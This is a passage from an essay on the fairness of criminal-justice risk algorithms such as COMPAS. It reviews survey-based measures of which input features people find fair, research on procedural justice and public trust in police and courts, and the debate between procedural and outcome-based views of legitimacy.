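Submodularity is useful because the number of possible models grows so fast. Nine features allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and thirty allow about 1.1 billion. A developer might want the most accurate model whose unfairness stays under some limit, or the least unfair model that reaches a certain accuracy. The unfairness of a set of features can never exceed the sum of the unfairness of its members, so two features can't be far worse together than their separate scores suggest. The computer scientists Rishabh Iyer and Jeff Bilmes had already published fast algorithms that solve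 problems with this structure without trying every combination, with a guaranteed limit on how far the answer can fall short of the best one.

The guarantee also requires accuracy to be submodular, which is only approximately true for these models. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore compared the fast method with an exhaustive search, and the fast method came close to the best possible answers. When minimising unfairness, it sometimes missed the accuracy target, but never by more than 0.6 percentage points. On the Broward County data, with no unfairness allowed, it returned a model with no features. As they raised the limit on unfairness, it chose prior offences, then added acceptable but less informative features such as the charge. At a limit of 0.55, it dropped several of these to make room for age, and accuracy jumped.

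The proof only works if each feature has a fixed group of objectors. Feature-apriori fairness meets this condition. The other two measures depend on whether a feature raises accuracy or disparity, which may depend on what else is in the model. In the 2016 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested each feature by removing it from the model and keeping the others. Suppose again that respondents 4, 5 and 6 accept age if it raises accuracy, and that it does so in an empty model but not in one that already has prior offences and the charge. Seven people accept age in the empty model, so adding it raises unfairness by 0.3. In the larger model, the three respondents withdraw their approval, and adding age raises unfairness by 0.5. This kind of unfairness isn't submodular, because adding age raises it more in the larger model.

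The 2018 paper tests each feature alone against a model with no features. A feature counts as raising accuracy only if the improvement is at least 5 per cent of the gap between that empty model and a model with every feature. If the empty model were right 56 per cent of the time and the full one 68 per cent, the feature would have to add at least 0.6 of a percentage point by itself. Because the result doesn't depend on what else the model contains, each feature has a fixed group of objectors and the same proof covers all three measures. The drawback is that respondents 4, 5 and 6 now count as accepting age because of an accuracy gain that it doesn't bring to the larger model. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that other reasonable choices gave similar results on their data.

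### What the surveys found

For the 2016 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They showed each worker nine features from ProPublica's Broward County data and asked whether it was fair to use each one to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. They then asked whether it would be fair if it made the estimate more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment. These are the percentages who answered "fair":

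| Feature | If it raises disparity | No information about effects | If it raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Age | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Gender | 24% | 26% | 55% |
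| Race | 17% | 21% | 42% |

The prospect of greater accuracy doubled support for using race, but most workers still thought it unfair. It also raised support for using gender from a quarter of workers to a small majority. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers recount in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2021) that Eric Loomis objected to COMPAS taking his gender into account, and that the Wisconsin court saw no breach of due process because the purpose was to make the predictions more accurate.

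Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a logistic regression model on each of the 512 combinations of features. Logistic regression is a standard method that gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. The most accurate model used six features, including age, gender and race. It was right 68.1 per cent of the time and had a feature-apriori fairness of 0.12. A model that used only prior offences was right 63.0 per cent of the time and had a fairness of 0.95. A model with no features, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was right 55.6 per cent of the time.

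Prior offences alone gave about three fifths of the available improvement in accuracy. Giving up the remaining five percentage points would mean about 360 more wrong predictions in a group the size of ProPublica's 7,214 defendants. Some of those mistakes would keep people in jail who would not have reoffended, and those people might ask why others' discomfort with using age should outweigh their freedom.

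For the 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 200 workers judge each feature and left "fair" undefined because they wanted people's intuitions. They also added 2011 data on stop-and-frisk, a programme in which New York police officers stopped and questioned people they suspected of a crime, and used it to predict whether someone was carrying an illegal weapon. About 97 per cent of the cases had the same outcome, so a model could have been about 97 per cent accurate by always predicting it. The researchers therefore rebalanced the data to make the two outcomes equally common.

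The workers judged 30 features from these records. They thought it fairest to use reasons closely connected with the crime, such as suspicion of a violent offence. They thought it less fair to use "acting furtively", and least fair to use sex and race. In both datasets, they mostly rated people's actions as fairer to use than their physical characteristics. One exception was fitting a relevant description, which workers thought fair to use even though it is largely physical.

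In their 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tested whether models with acceptable inputs have fair results. They measured outcome fairness by adding the gap between the false positive rates for white and non-white people to the gap between their false negative rates, then putting a minus sign in front of the total. Scores run from −2, the worst, to 0. COMPAS would score about −0.4 on ProPublica's figures for Black and white defendants. In both datasets, every model with high process fairness also had high outcome fairness.

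Among models with disputed features, some had nearly equal error rates and others had very unequal ones, so equal error rates did not show that a model's process was fair. The most accurate model in the 2016 paper had a fairly small total gap in error rates, 0.23, although its process fairness was only 0.12. Process fairness also reduced accuracy more than equalising error rates did. Earlier researchers had found that developers could often equalise error rates with little loss of accuracy, but satisfying people's objections meant giving up informative features.

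Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not expect the link between process fairness and outcome fairness to hold in general. In these two datasets, the features that people approved of had little statistical connection with race, and the link could disappear wherever approved features are proxies for race. Part of the result may also arise because models with high process fairness tend to use few features. A model with no features makes the same prediction about everyone, so its error rates are the same for every group, and a model with few features may not differ much from it. Bias in the arrest records could also distort the Broward County error rates.

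### Why people object

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) looked for the reasons behind such judgments. They proposed that people consider eight properties of a feature, adding four to reliability, relevance, privacy and choice. The added properties are whether the feature causes the outcome, whether using it could cause a vicious cycle, whether using it could harm legally protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group could cause it. For example, using the number of a defendant's friends with arrest records could create a vicious cycle. If courts give longer sentences to people whose friends have records, more people will have friends with records.

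In a pilot survey, relevance was the most common reason people gave for their judgment, appearing in 74 per cent of answers. Fewer than 3 per cent gave a reason outside the list. The main survey had 576 respondents, 196 from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel that roughly matched the American population. They rated ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire on a seven-point scale, both for fairness and for each of the eight properties.

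Almost everyone in the Mechanical Turk group thought it fair to use the current charges (95 per cent) and the defendant's own criminal history (94 per cent). But a majority thought it unfair to use five of the ten kinds of information: attitudes to crime, the safety of the neighbourhood, the criminal history of family and friends, social life, and education. Opinion was almost evenly divided on personality questions, such as whether the defendant can "sweet talk" people, with 46 per cent calling their use fair and 44 per cent unfair. None of the five kinds that a majority thought unfair is a protected characteristic such as race or gender, so anti-discrimination law does not restrict their use. Judging inputs therefore raises concerns that comparisons between groups would miss.

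Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that they could predict whether someone would call a feature fair from that person's ratings of the eight properties. A single simple model was right about 88 per cent of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87 per cent for the panel. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47, which would turn an even chance into one of about 71 per cent. Reliability, choice and causing the outcome also made a "fair" judgment more likely, while privacy concerns and vicious cycles made it less likely. The two properties concerning discrimination had no significant effect in this survey.

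Since the same model worked for most respondents, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason in similar ways and differ mainly over the facts. Two people may agree that it is fairer to use a feature that causes crime but disagree about whether money trouble causes crime. The respondents disagreed most about causes and about effects on protected groups. The researchers hope that better data could settle some of these questions and bring people closer to agreement about which features are fair.

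That hope depends on relevance being a matter of fact. The survey asked whether information was "relevant for making this decision". Someone who believes that school grades predict crime may still call them irrelevant because she thinks they should not affect bail. Her relevance rating would then partly repeat her fairness rating, and no amount of data would settle the disagreement.

In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021), Albach and James Wright surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about decisions on bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Relevance alone usually predicted fairness judgments better than the other seven properties of an input combined. A further survey replaced "relevance" with the more factual "increases accuracy", which was also usually the best predictor. The reasoning carried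 over between kinds of decision, since a model trained on answers about one predicted answers about the others with about 80 per cent accuracy. In one exception, when Albach left white respondents out of the hospital data, whether a feature caused the outcome predicted the remaining respondents' judgments better than whether it increased accuracy.

Albach concludes that people mainly care whether a feature makes the decision more accurate. If so, input fairness looks much less independent of results than it first appeared. But people who think a feature is useful may also approve of it for other reasons, and people who dislike a feature may be quick to doubt that it works. In the 2016 survey, 58 per cent of the workers rejected using race even assuming it made the estimates more accurate, so accuracy can't be all that people care about.

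Nyarko and colleagues ran an experiment on how people's views about inputs relate to outcomes. They asked a representative sample of Americans, as well as computer scientists and lawyers, about scores that judges use to decide whom to detain before trial. People generally wanted these scores to ignore race and gender. They often gave moral reasons, and hardly anyone mentioned outcomes. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to read two paragraphs about how ignoring these features could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants. A score that ignores gender can overstate the risk that women will reoffend. Where police arrest Black people more readily, an old arrest may also be weaker evidence of future crime for a Black defendant than for a white one, so a score that ignores race may overstate the Black defendant's risk.

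Support for using race and gender rose substantially in all three groups. Much of the increase came from a sizeable minority who, when forced to choose, said that making disadvantaged groups worse off concerned them more than classifying people by race or gender. These people seem to treat ignoring race and gender as a rule of thumb for getting better results, while others may well hold it as a principle.

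A defender of input fairness can accept all this, since feature-accuracy and feature-disparity fairness already let people change their minds when they learn what a feature does. It is harder to argue that approval of the inputs makes a decision legitimate whatever its results, because many of the people who approve would withdraw their approval if the results were bad.

### Who disagrees with whom

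If people disagree about inputs, a model's score depends on who answers the survey. In the 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk workers, very conservative respondents rated most features as fairer than very liberal respondents did, and the liberals were more put off by a feature that increased disparity. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues studied such differences in more detail in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022). They asked 329 Americans to rate the fairness of eight of the Broward County features on a seven-point scale, and compared the ratings with each person's age, education, gender, race, politics and experience of the courts.

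Only politics made a significant difference across all the features taken together. Each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale was associated with a rating 0.236 points higher, or nearly a point between the two ends. Yet liberals and conservatives ranked the features in almost the same order. A survey with more conservatives would therefore tend to raise every model's score, but would probably not much change which features people wanted to remove first. A county that required a score of, say, 0.8 could pass or fail the same model depending on whom it surveyed.

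People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies about 0.8 points lower than other people did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Only about 48 people had attended one, and the study cannot show that attending changed their minds. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the bodies overseeing such algorithms include people with direct experience of the decisions and people with different political views. A survey of the general public would include few people with that experience unless the organisers looked for them.

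### What a high score leaves out

A county could get a perfect score by jailing every defendant until trial. Its rule would use no features, so nobody could object to any, and all three measures would be 1.0. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues treat the model with no features as a baseline and point out that it is useless for predicting who will reoffend. They ask developers to balance fairness against accuracy, so they would not recommend such a model in practice. But we cannot tell from the score alone whether a decision procedure is any good.

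The measures also don't capture the objection that a model ignored something. Adding a feature can never raise a model's fairness under the 2018 definitions. The model that uses only prior offences scores 0.95, although it gives a shoplifter the same risk as an armed robber with the same number of offences. Defendants may resent this as much as being asked about their parents. Such an omission can itself be a wrong on Grant and colleagues' account of what decision-makers owe people.

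Someone might approve of every feature in a model and still object to the model, because she objects to a combination of features or to the weight given to one of them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues assume that a person will find a model fair only if she finds every feature fair, but they then count everyone who meets that condition as finding the model's process fair. A formula that gave people lower risk scores the more crimes they had committed would still score 0.95 on their measure, because the survey covers only whether prior offences may count, not how. Checking how a model uses its features to reach a decision requires other measures.

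Authorisation, openness and appeal make no difference to the score either. COMPAS would produce the same score whether or not a legislature had approved its use in sentencing, Northpointe had published the formula, or Loomis could correct a wrong answer. A court could demand all three as well as acceptable inputs. It would need some openness in any case, because the public can't judge a model's features without knowing which ones it uses.

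### Whose judgment counts

The majority may be prejudiced. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, object that all three measures rely on people's opinions of each feature, which may bring in hidden discrimination and may change over time. If most people in a town thought it fair to use religion to decide who gets a loan, a model that used it could score well on these measures, even if the few who objected were the people the bank was turning away.

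The 2016 survey shows how easily this could happen unintentionally. Of the 100 workers, 84 were white and only 3 were Black, although the survey concerned a tool that had become notorious for its errors about Black defendants. Among the white workers, 87 per cent said they would still consider it fair to use prior offences if doing so made Black people more likely to get a high-risk assessment, compared with 63 per cent of the others. With only 16 people in the smaller group, the gap may be due to chance, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge of the differences they found. Either way, the overall figure of 83 per cent mostly reflects white workers' views.

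The researchers have some answers to this. In the 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they do not claim Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask, and that the same method would work with experts or any other group. In the study of the eight properties, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deny that the reasoning they found is "objectively true" and expect it to vary with a society's norms. The feature-disparity question also lets people reject a feature because of its effect on a minority. These answers do not protect a minority whose interests the majority doesn't care about. They also leave open who should choose the panel and what gives it any authority, since a survey is not an election and its respondents are not accountable to anyone for the result. On Stone and Mittelstadt's view, a firm that removed every unpopular feature from its model would still need someone with the right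 to authorise the model.

The survey questions also name the exact feature people are judging, information that most people facing an automated decision don't have. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that people judge a system mainly by their own idea of how it works and which features it uses, and that this idea is often incomplete or wrong. A defendant might resent a score because he wrongly assumes that it includes his race. If the hypothesis is right, an agency that dropped every disputed feature might gain little public trust until people found out.

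## The case from public trust in institutions

People may misunderstand how an algorithm works, but they can usually tell whether an official listened to them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such treatment affects attitudes to courts, police forces and governments. Many conclude that fair treatment leads people to accept an authority's right to decide, even when it decides against them. If so, a court that adopts an algorithm could lose public support even if its decisions became more accurate.

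### What people count as fair

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker laid the foundations of this research in a 1975 book on procedural justice. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, explain that Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before anyone decides, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. A defendant has process control if his lawyer can call witnesses, but the judge or jury has decision control.

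In 1980, Leventhal, Karuza and Fry proposed six rules. People will think a procedure fair, they suggested, if the decision-maker

- applies it consistently
- does not act out of self-interest
- uses accurate information
- gives people a way to get the decision corrected
- takes account of everyone whom the decision affects
- follows moral and ethical standards.

COMPAS only partly meets these rules, since it is consistent but Eric Loomis had only a limited chance to correct his score. Other researchers, including Robert Bies, added rules that officials should, for example, explain their reasons and treat people with respect.

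Tom Tyler applied these ideas to the law in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He argued that people who think the police and courts act fairly come to see them as legitimate, and therefore feel they ought to obey. He argued against the view that people obey mainly out of self-interest, for example to avoid punishment. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe legitimacy as a sense of obligation to obey the authorities, together with trust and confidence in them. This is perceived legitimacy, since it consists of what people feel.

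Research on policing usually divides fair treatment into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. An officer who stops a driver gives her a voice by asking for her side of the story. He shows neutrality by explaining that he stops everyone who drives that fast, and respect by being polite. If he also says that children cross the road nearby, she may believe that he cares about safety and isn't just trying to meet a quota.

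### Why treatment might matter

Thibaut and Walker's explanation was self-interest, since people who can influence a process may expect a better result. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having a voice does make people think they will get what they want. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) discuss two other explanations, that people care about fairness for moral reasons and that they care about their relationships with others.

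Tyler and Meares (2014) favour the explanation based on relationships, arguing that people learn from their treatment what an authority thinks of them and their groups. A driver whom an officer insults learns that the officer thinks poorly of him, even if he gets no ticket. It is less clear what he would learn from a computer, which has no opinion of him, although he might learn something from an agency's decision to use one. Posch tested this psychology in a randomised trial in Scotland and in experiments with online participants, and found that a personal sense of power, not social identity, explained the effect of fair treatment. This seems closer to Thibaut and Walker's emphasis on control.

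People may also use the fairness of a procedure to judge an outcome they can't evaluate directly. A defendant sentenced to six years in prison rarely knows what sentences similar defendants received, but he knows whether the judge let him speak, so he may use that to decide whether the sentence was fair. Psychologists call this idea fairness heuristic theory. It implies that procedure should matter most when outcomes are hardest to evaluate, which is also when officials could most easily mislead people.

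### Surveys and experiments

Tyler's main evidence came from a Chicago study, which Hamilton (1991) describes in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. To study the effects of experience, Tyler used the 652 people in the first round and the 291 in the second who had dealt personally with the police or courts and had a stake in the result.

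People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler compares the influence of legitimacy and personal morality with that of the perceived risk of punishment, and reports that both legitimacy and morality affected compliance. Fair procedures were crucial to legitimacy. People judged the procedures mainly by things other than the result, such as whether they could express themselves.

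Interviewing the same people twice let Tyler see how their views changed after an encounter with the law. But Tyler did not randomly assign them to polite or rude officers, and relied on their own reports of whether they obeyed the law. Hamilton warns that other causal models might fit the data equally well, and that the results from the repeated interviews most need replication. She also doubts that the theory holds everywhere, because revolutionary leaders tend to talk more about who gets what than about procedure. She suggests that letting people complain freely about a potato shortage may not keep a government in power for long.

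Brockner and Wiesenfeld studied how procedure combines with outcome favourability, or roughly whether a decision goes a person's way. They also count whether the person thinks the outcome is fair, because the two usually go together. Drawing on 45 independent samples, they found that a fair procedure makes the most difference to people who get a bad outcome. For example, employees might rate their company out of ten after a pay review. Those who get a rise might give it 8 if the review was fair and 7 if it was unfair, a difference of one point. Those who get nothing might give it 7 and 3, a difference of four points.

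In one of the experiments, Jerald Greenberg had people do a clerical task and then gave them a chance to take money that was not theirs. They stole the most when he had both underpaid them and used an unfair procedure. A survey of 1,100 employees of an American bank found a similar pattern in their commitment to the company, and studies in Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands found one in other attitudes.

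Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, and they thought the measures too varied to combine statistically. The review therefore shows that the pattern is common, but not how large it is. In *Casting process–outcome interaction effects broadly*, Brockner later adds that the pattern may not appear when the two sides have equal status or when people are fairly sure of their standing in an organisation. This fits Tyler and Meares's explanation, since people who are sure of their standing have less to learn from how others treat them.

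Brockner and colleagues point out in *High procedural fairness* that the pattern also changes when people evaluate themselves. In the few studies of self-evaluation that Brockner and Wiesenfeld found, the outcome tended to matter more when the procedure was fair. One possible reason is that a job applicant who loses a fair competition can blame only herself. A fair procedure might therefore protect an institution's reputation but do some harm to the self-esteem of the people it turns down.

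### A trial with police officers

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, ran a randomised trial in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They selected 120 high-crime residential street segments and 28 patrol officers, and randomly divided both into two groups. One group of officers received 40 hours of training in voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives, including role-playing. The other received half a day of training on how to police such places. Each group then patrolled its own streets for nine months.

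The training changed how the officers behaved. Observers joined officers on 129 shifts, without knowing which of them had been trained, and recorded 508 interactions with the public. The trained officers scored an average of 27.8 on an index of fair treatment, compared with 23.8 for the others, and were less often disrespectful. They also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent on their streets relative to the other streets, although calls from the public about crime did not differ significantly. Residents of the trained officers' streets were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

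But the training did not significantly change how fair or legitimate residents thought the police were. The differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support Tyler's model, in which fair treatment works by increasing legitimacy.

There may be other reasons for this result. The trained officers provided only about half to three fifths of the policing on their streets, so residents still met many untrained ones. The survey covered residents in general, many of whom may not have dealt with the police during the trial. It could reliably detect only effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more, so it might have missed a smaller improvement. The pandemic also reduced the final survey in Houston to 109 people. Still, recorded crime fell without a measurable rise in legitimacy, so something other than legitimacy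 probably accounts for much of the fall.

### Winning and losing

People who get the outcome they want tend to think the procedure was fair. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that this has misled researchers, because a study that links perceived fairness to acceptance may partly be measuring the effect of the outcome. They therefore ran 28 experiments in Sweden that varied the procedure itself.

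In nine of these experiments, researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The classes decided in different ways, such as by direct vote or through representatives. In the other experiments, people read about a public decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They said which outcome they wanted, then learned what the decision was and who had made it.

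The first experiment involved 312 adults whom the researchers recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station. It compared a referendum with a decision by expert administrators. The effects were these:

| | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance through perceived fairness | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts | 0.285 | 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108 | −0.011 | 0.097 |
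| Getting the preferred outcome | 0.196 | 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074 | 0.323 | 0.397 |

Perceived fairness affected acceptance (0.378), but changing the procedure and getting the preferred outcome each had only a moderate effect on perceived fairness. In total, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about four times as much as holding a referendum did.

Esaiasson and colleagues report that outcomes consistently had about twice as much influence as procedures in the main experiments. In the last experiment, a representative sample of 1,001 Swedes considered a local ban on begging. Getting the outcome they preferred had an effect of 0.416, while holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council had an effect of 0.024, which was not statistically significant.

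Many of these experiments compared procedures that were all fairly respectable, and people may react more strongly when officials break the rules. In one of the school experiments, the researchers forced some classes to vote again in favour of the option that had lost. Procedure then had an effect of 0.135, more than half that of the outcome (0.249). The experiments also concerned decisions about whole groups, whereas a bail or benefit decision concerns one person. Esaiasson and colleagues leave open whether procedure matters more for decisions about individuals, and researchers have since run experiments on such decisions made by algorithms.

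They also accept that fair procedures may build trust in the long run, even if they rarely reconcile people to a particular decision. This matches earlier findings, summarised by Brockner and Wiesenfeld, that people's satisfaction with a result depends mostly on the outcome, while their opinion of the institution depends mostly on the procedure. Tyler's theory is mainly about people's opinion of the institution. But losing may also affect how people remember the procedure. In a separate study, Esaiasson and colleagues found that people give politicians credit for listening and explaining, but those who lose find it hard to believe that anyone listened.

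### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, see no good evidence that police forces can reduce crime by treating people more fairly. People who think the police are fair do tend to see them as legitimate and to say they obey the law, but fair treatment may not be the cause. Someone who already respects the police may judge the same traffic stop more generously, and someone who often breaks the law may resent any officer.

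Nagin and Telep mainly object that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, under the influence of history, culture, neighbours and family, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change those views much. They also doubt that politeness prevents robbery or assault, since most people already accept the laws against these crimes, whatever they think of the police.

Defenders of the theory have some experimental evidence. Tyler has replied that experiments in other settings are a good enough basis for reform, and Posch concludes from the Scottish trial and the online experiments that fair treatment affects legitimacy. To test whether existing attitudes explain this link, researchers had adolescents read about a police encounter and varied whether the officer was impartial and let people speak. Both behaviours made the officer seem fairer and more legitimate. The participants'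 earlier views of police legitimacy did not predict how fair they thought the officer was, though in some cases their earlier delinquency did. These results suggest that treatment affects what people think of an officer in a story, but they don't show that it lastingly changes what people think of the police or whether they commit crimes.

Nagin and Telep say that fair treatment has social value even if it does not reduce crime. Many supporters of fair procedures would agree, but this is a different argument from the one about public trust, because if officials owe people respect, they owe it whether or not it wins their trust.

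### Satisfied with a bad deal

MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, warning that people care about it so much that others can manipulate and exploit them. A welfare office could decide to cut a claimant's benefits and then hold a friendly hearing that had no chance of changing the decision. If she left feeling that someone had listened, she might not appeal, and the office would have gained her trust even though it had wronged her. In *The limits of procedural justice*, David Thacher argues that any tactic that helps the police gain compliance needs moral and legal scrutiny, and that research on how well such tactics work has obscured this need.

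A supporter of Tyler can reply that the welfare office only pretended to be fair. Leventhal's rules require accurate information and a real chance to correct errors, which a sham hearing doesn't provide. MacCoun did not give up on the theory, and later wrote a paper with Tyler and Phillip Goff, Tyler and colleagues (2015), that supports policing based on willing cooperation. The trained officers in Weisburd's trial also made far fewer arrests, so the benefit to people on their streets went beyond politer treatment.

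Esaiasson's experiments make MacCoun's warning less worrying. If people care mostly about outcomes, a pleasant hearing will not easily pacify someone who has lost her benefits. But this reassurance depends on procedures having less influence than Tyler hoped, so it does not help his theory. People who can't tell whether an outcome is good or bad may still be easy to mislead.

### Opaque algorithms and trust

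In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Purves and Davis (2022) argue that opaque algorithms can damage the legitimacy of the police and courts, even if the algorithms are reasonably fair and more accurate than people.

1. People depend on the police and courts for peace, security and justice, because the state has a monopoly on force and they have no feasible alternative.
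2. An institution is fully trustworthy only if it is competent, its rules and incentives reliably make its staff do what people depend on them to do, and people have adequate reason to believe all this.
3. Opaque algorithms make it harder for the police and courts to give people such reasons, and may make them less competent too.
4. An institution that becomes less trustworthy has a weaker claim to legitimacy.
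5. So opaque algorithms threaten the legitimacy of the police and courts.

Premise 2 adapts the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trust between individuals. Purves and Davis apply it to the Rampart scandal, which implicated as many as 70 Los Angeles police officers in crimes such as stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. An internal inquiry found inadequate supervision, which Purves and Davis think would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it. They illustrate the need for evidence with a teacher who may grade essays impartially but gives her students little reason to think so if she never comments on their work.

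Premise 3 covers the trade secrecy and complexity that worry Danaher, as well as officials who hide how they use a system. Even the people who use a system may not understand it. When the sociologist Sarah Brayne asked how the Los Angeles police's crime-prediction program worked, one captain said it involved "a mathematical equation I know nothing about". If activists suspect a department of hiding discrimination behind biased arrest records, opacity can stop them from checking and stop an honest department from proving them wrong.

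The activists could compare the program's results for different races, but Purves and Davis think this would not be enough. They cite Deborah Hellman's argument that an algorithm can compound an earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, a score that counts their limited education against them harms them a second time. Nobody can detect this harm without knowing which features the score uses.

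The claim about competence is weaker. Purves and Davis argue that officials lose expertise when they defer to a program, and that departments cannot correct faults in code they cannot inspect. They consider the objection that an algorithm might still make the institution more competent overall, but answer that there is hardly any evidence of this. Better evidence could therefore defeat this part of the argument, although people would still need some way to learn about that evidence.

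Purves and Davis defend premise 4 in two ways, the first of which concerns perceived legitimacy. If people distrust the police, they report fewer crimes and give less help to investigations. The police then solve fewer crimes, and trust falls further. This argument relies on Tyler's findings, so Nagin and Telep's doubts about cause and effect apply to it too. It also requires evidence that opacity causes distrust. Purves and Davis cite a 2018 survey in which 61 per cent of Black and 49 per cent of white respondents thought risk scores unfair to people up for parole, but these figures don't show that secrecy was the reason.

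The second defence concerns normative legitimacy. Being trustworthy may be part of what entitles an institution to use force. Purves and Davis add that rational people would not agree to hand power to a state they had no good reason to trust. This defence does not depend on Tyler's research and would hold even if secret algorithms were popular.

### Must the trust be deserved?

Purves and Davis say that a corrupt state cannot gain normative legitimacy by deceiving people into trusting it. But they accept that a trustworthy institution can lose legitimacy because people distrust it, whatever their reason.

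Suppose a false rumour spreads that a court's risk score uses race. If witnesses stop coming forward, the court will convict fewer guilty people, and Purves and Davis can say that the court's claim to authority weakens because it does its job less well. That is plausible if the damage is severe and lasting. But it would be strange if the court lost some of its right to try cases when the rumour began and regained it when a newspaper corrected the story.

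The argument is stronger if it depends on whether people have adequate reason to trust the court, not on whether they do trust it. A court that published its formula and let outsiders test it would then have met its obligation, even if some people still believed the rumour. Surveys of public trust would be only a rough indication of whether an institution is legitimate. This version is close to Lazar's publicity requirement, but it starts from people's dependence on the police and courts, while Lazar starts from the community's authority over those who hold power. Purves and Davis recommend regular audits by outside experts and suggest that the law could forbid public institutions from buying systems that nobody can audit.

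### How judges use the scores

An audit of the software would not show whether judges follow it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

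Many judges doubted the scores but used them when it suited them. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, said he wanted to know why a defendant had a high score before deciding whether to agree with it. But when he was in a hurry, he would go straight to the score. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score reflected a long criminal history. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, she detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine.

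Garcia may have been right both times, since the tool did not take weapons into account. But judges could cite a score when it agreed with them and set it aside when it did not. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When judges disagreed with a score, they would say they were ruling "despite" it and give a brief moral assessment of the case.

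Judges feared releasing someone who would then hurt somebody, and in two of the counties they had to stand for re-election. A judge who ignored a low score and jailed the defendant faced no similar risk. Esthappan concludes that judges used the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. But Judge Hall admitted to citing a score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up.

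The study shows that a judge can use a score to defend a decision made on other grounds. A member of the public who heard the opening announcement might trust the decision because of the tool, without knowing that the judge was free to ignore it. The study cannot show how often scores changed a decision, because it relies mostly on what judges said about themselves and Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience.

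## The case for judging decisions by their results

A judge can make the right or wrong decision about whom to jail, whether or not she uses a risk score properly. Instrumentalists about procedure hold that procedures are valuable because, and only so far as, they produce better decisions. A hearing is worth having if it reveals mistakes, a published formula if outsiders find faults in it, and a fixed rule if it prevents favouritism.

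On this view, a process that makes decisions less accurate needs a strong justification, because mistakes harm people. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment with the COMPAS data, replacing the most accurate model with the one people judged fairest would add about 500 wrong predictions per 10,000 defendants.

### Authority as a means to an end

Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, applies this reasoning to democracy. He holds that when democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. If even the right to vote depends on results, a right to inspect the formula used in bail decisions presumably does too.

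The consequences of a decision procedure include more than its accuracy. An instrumentalist can also count the fear of arbitrary arrest, the abuse of secret power and how mistakes are distributed among groups. She could therefore oppose an accurate but secret algorithm if she expected officials to abuse the secrecy.

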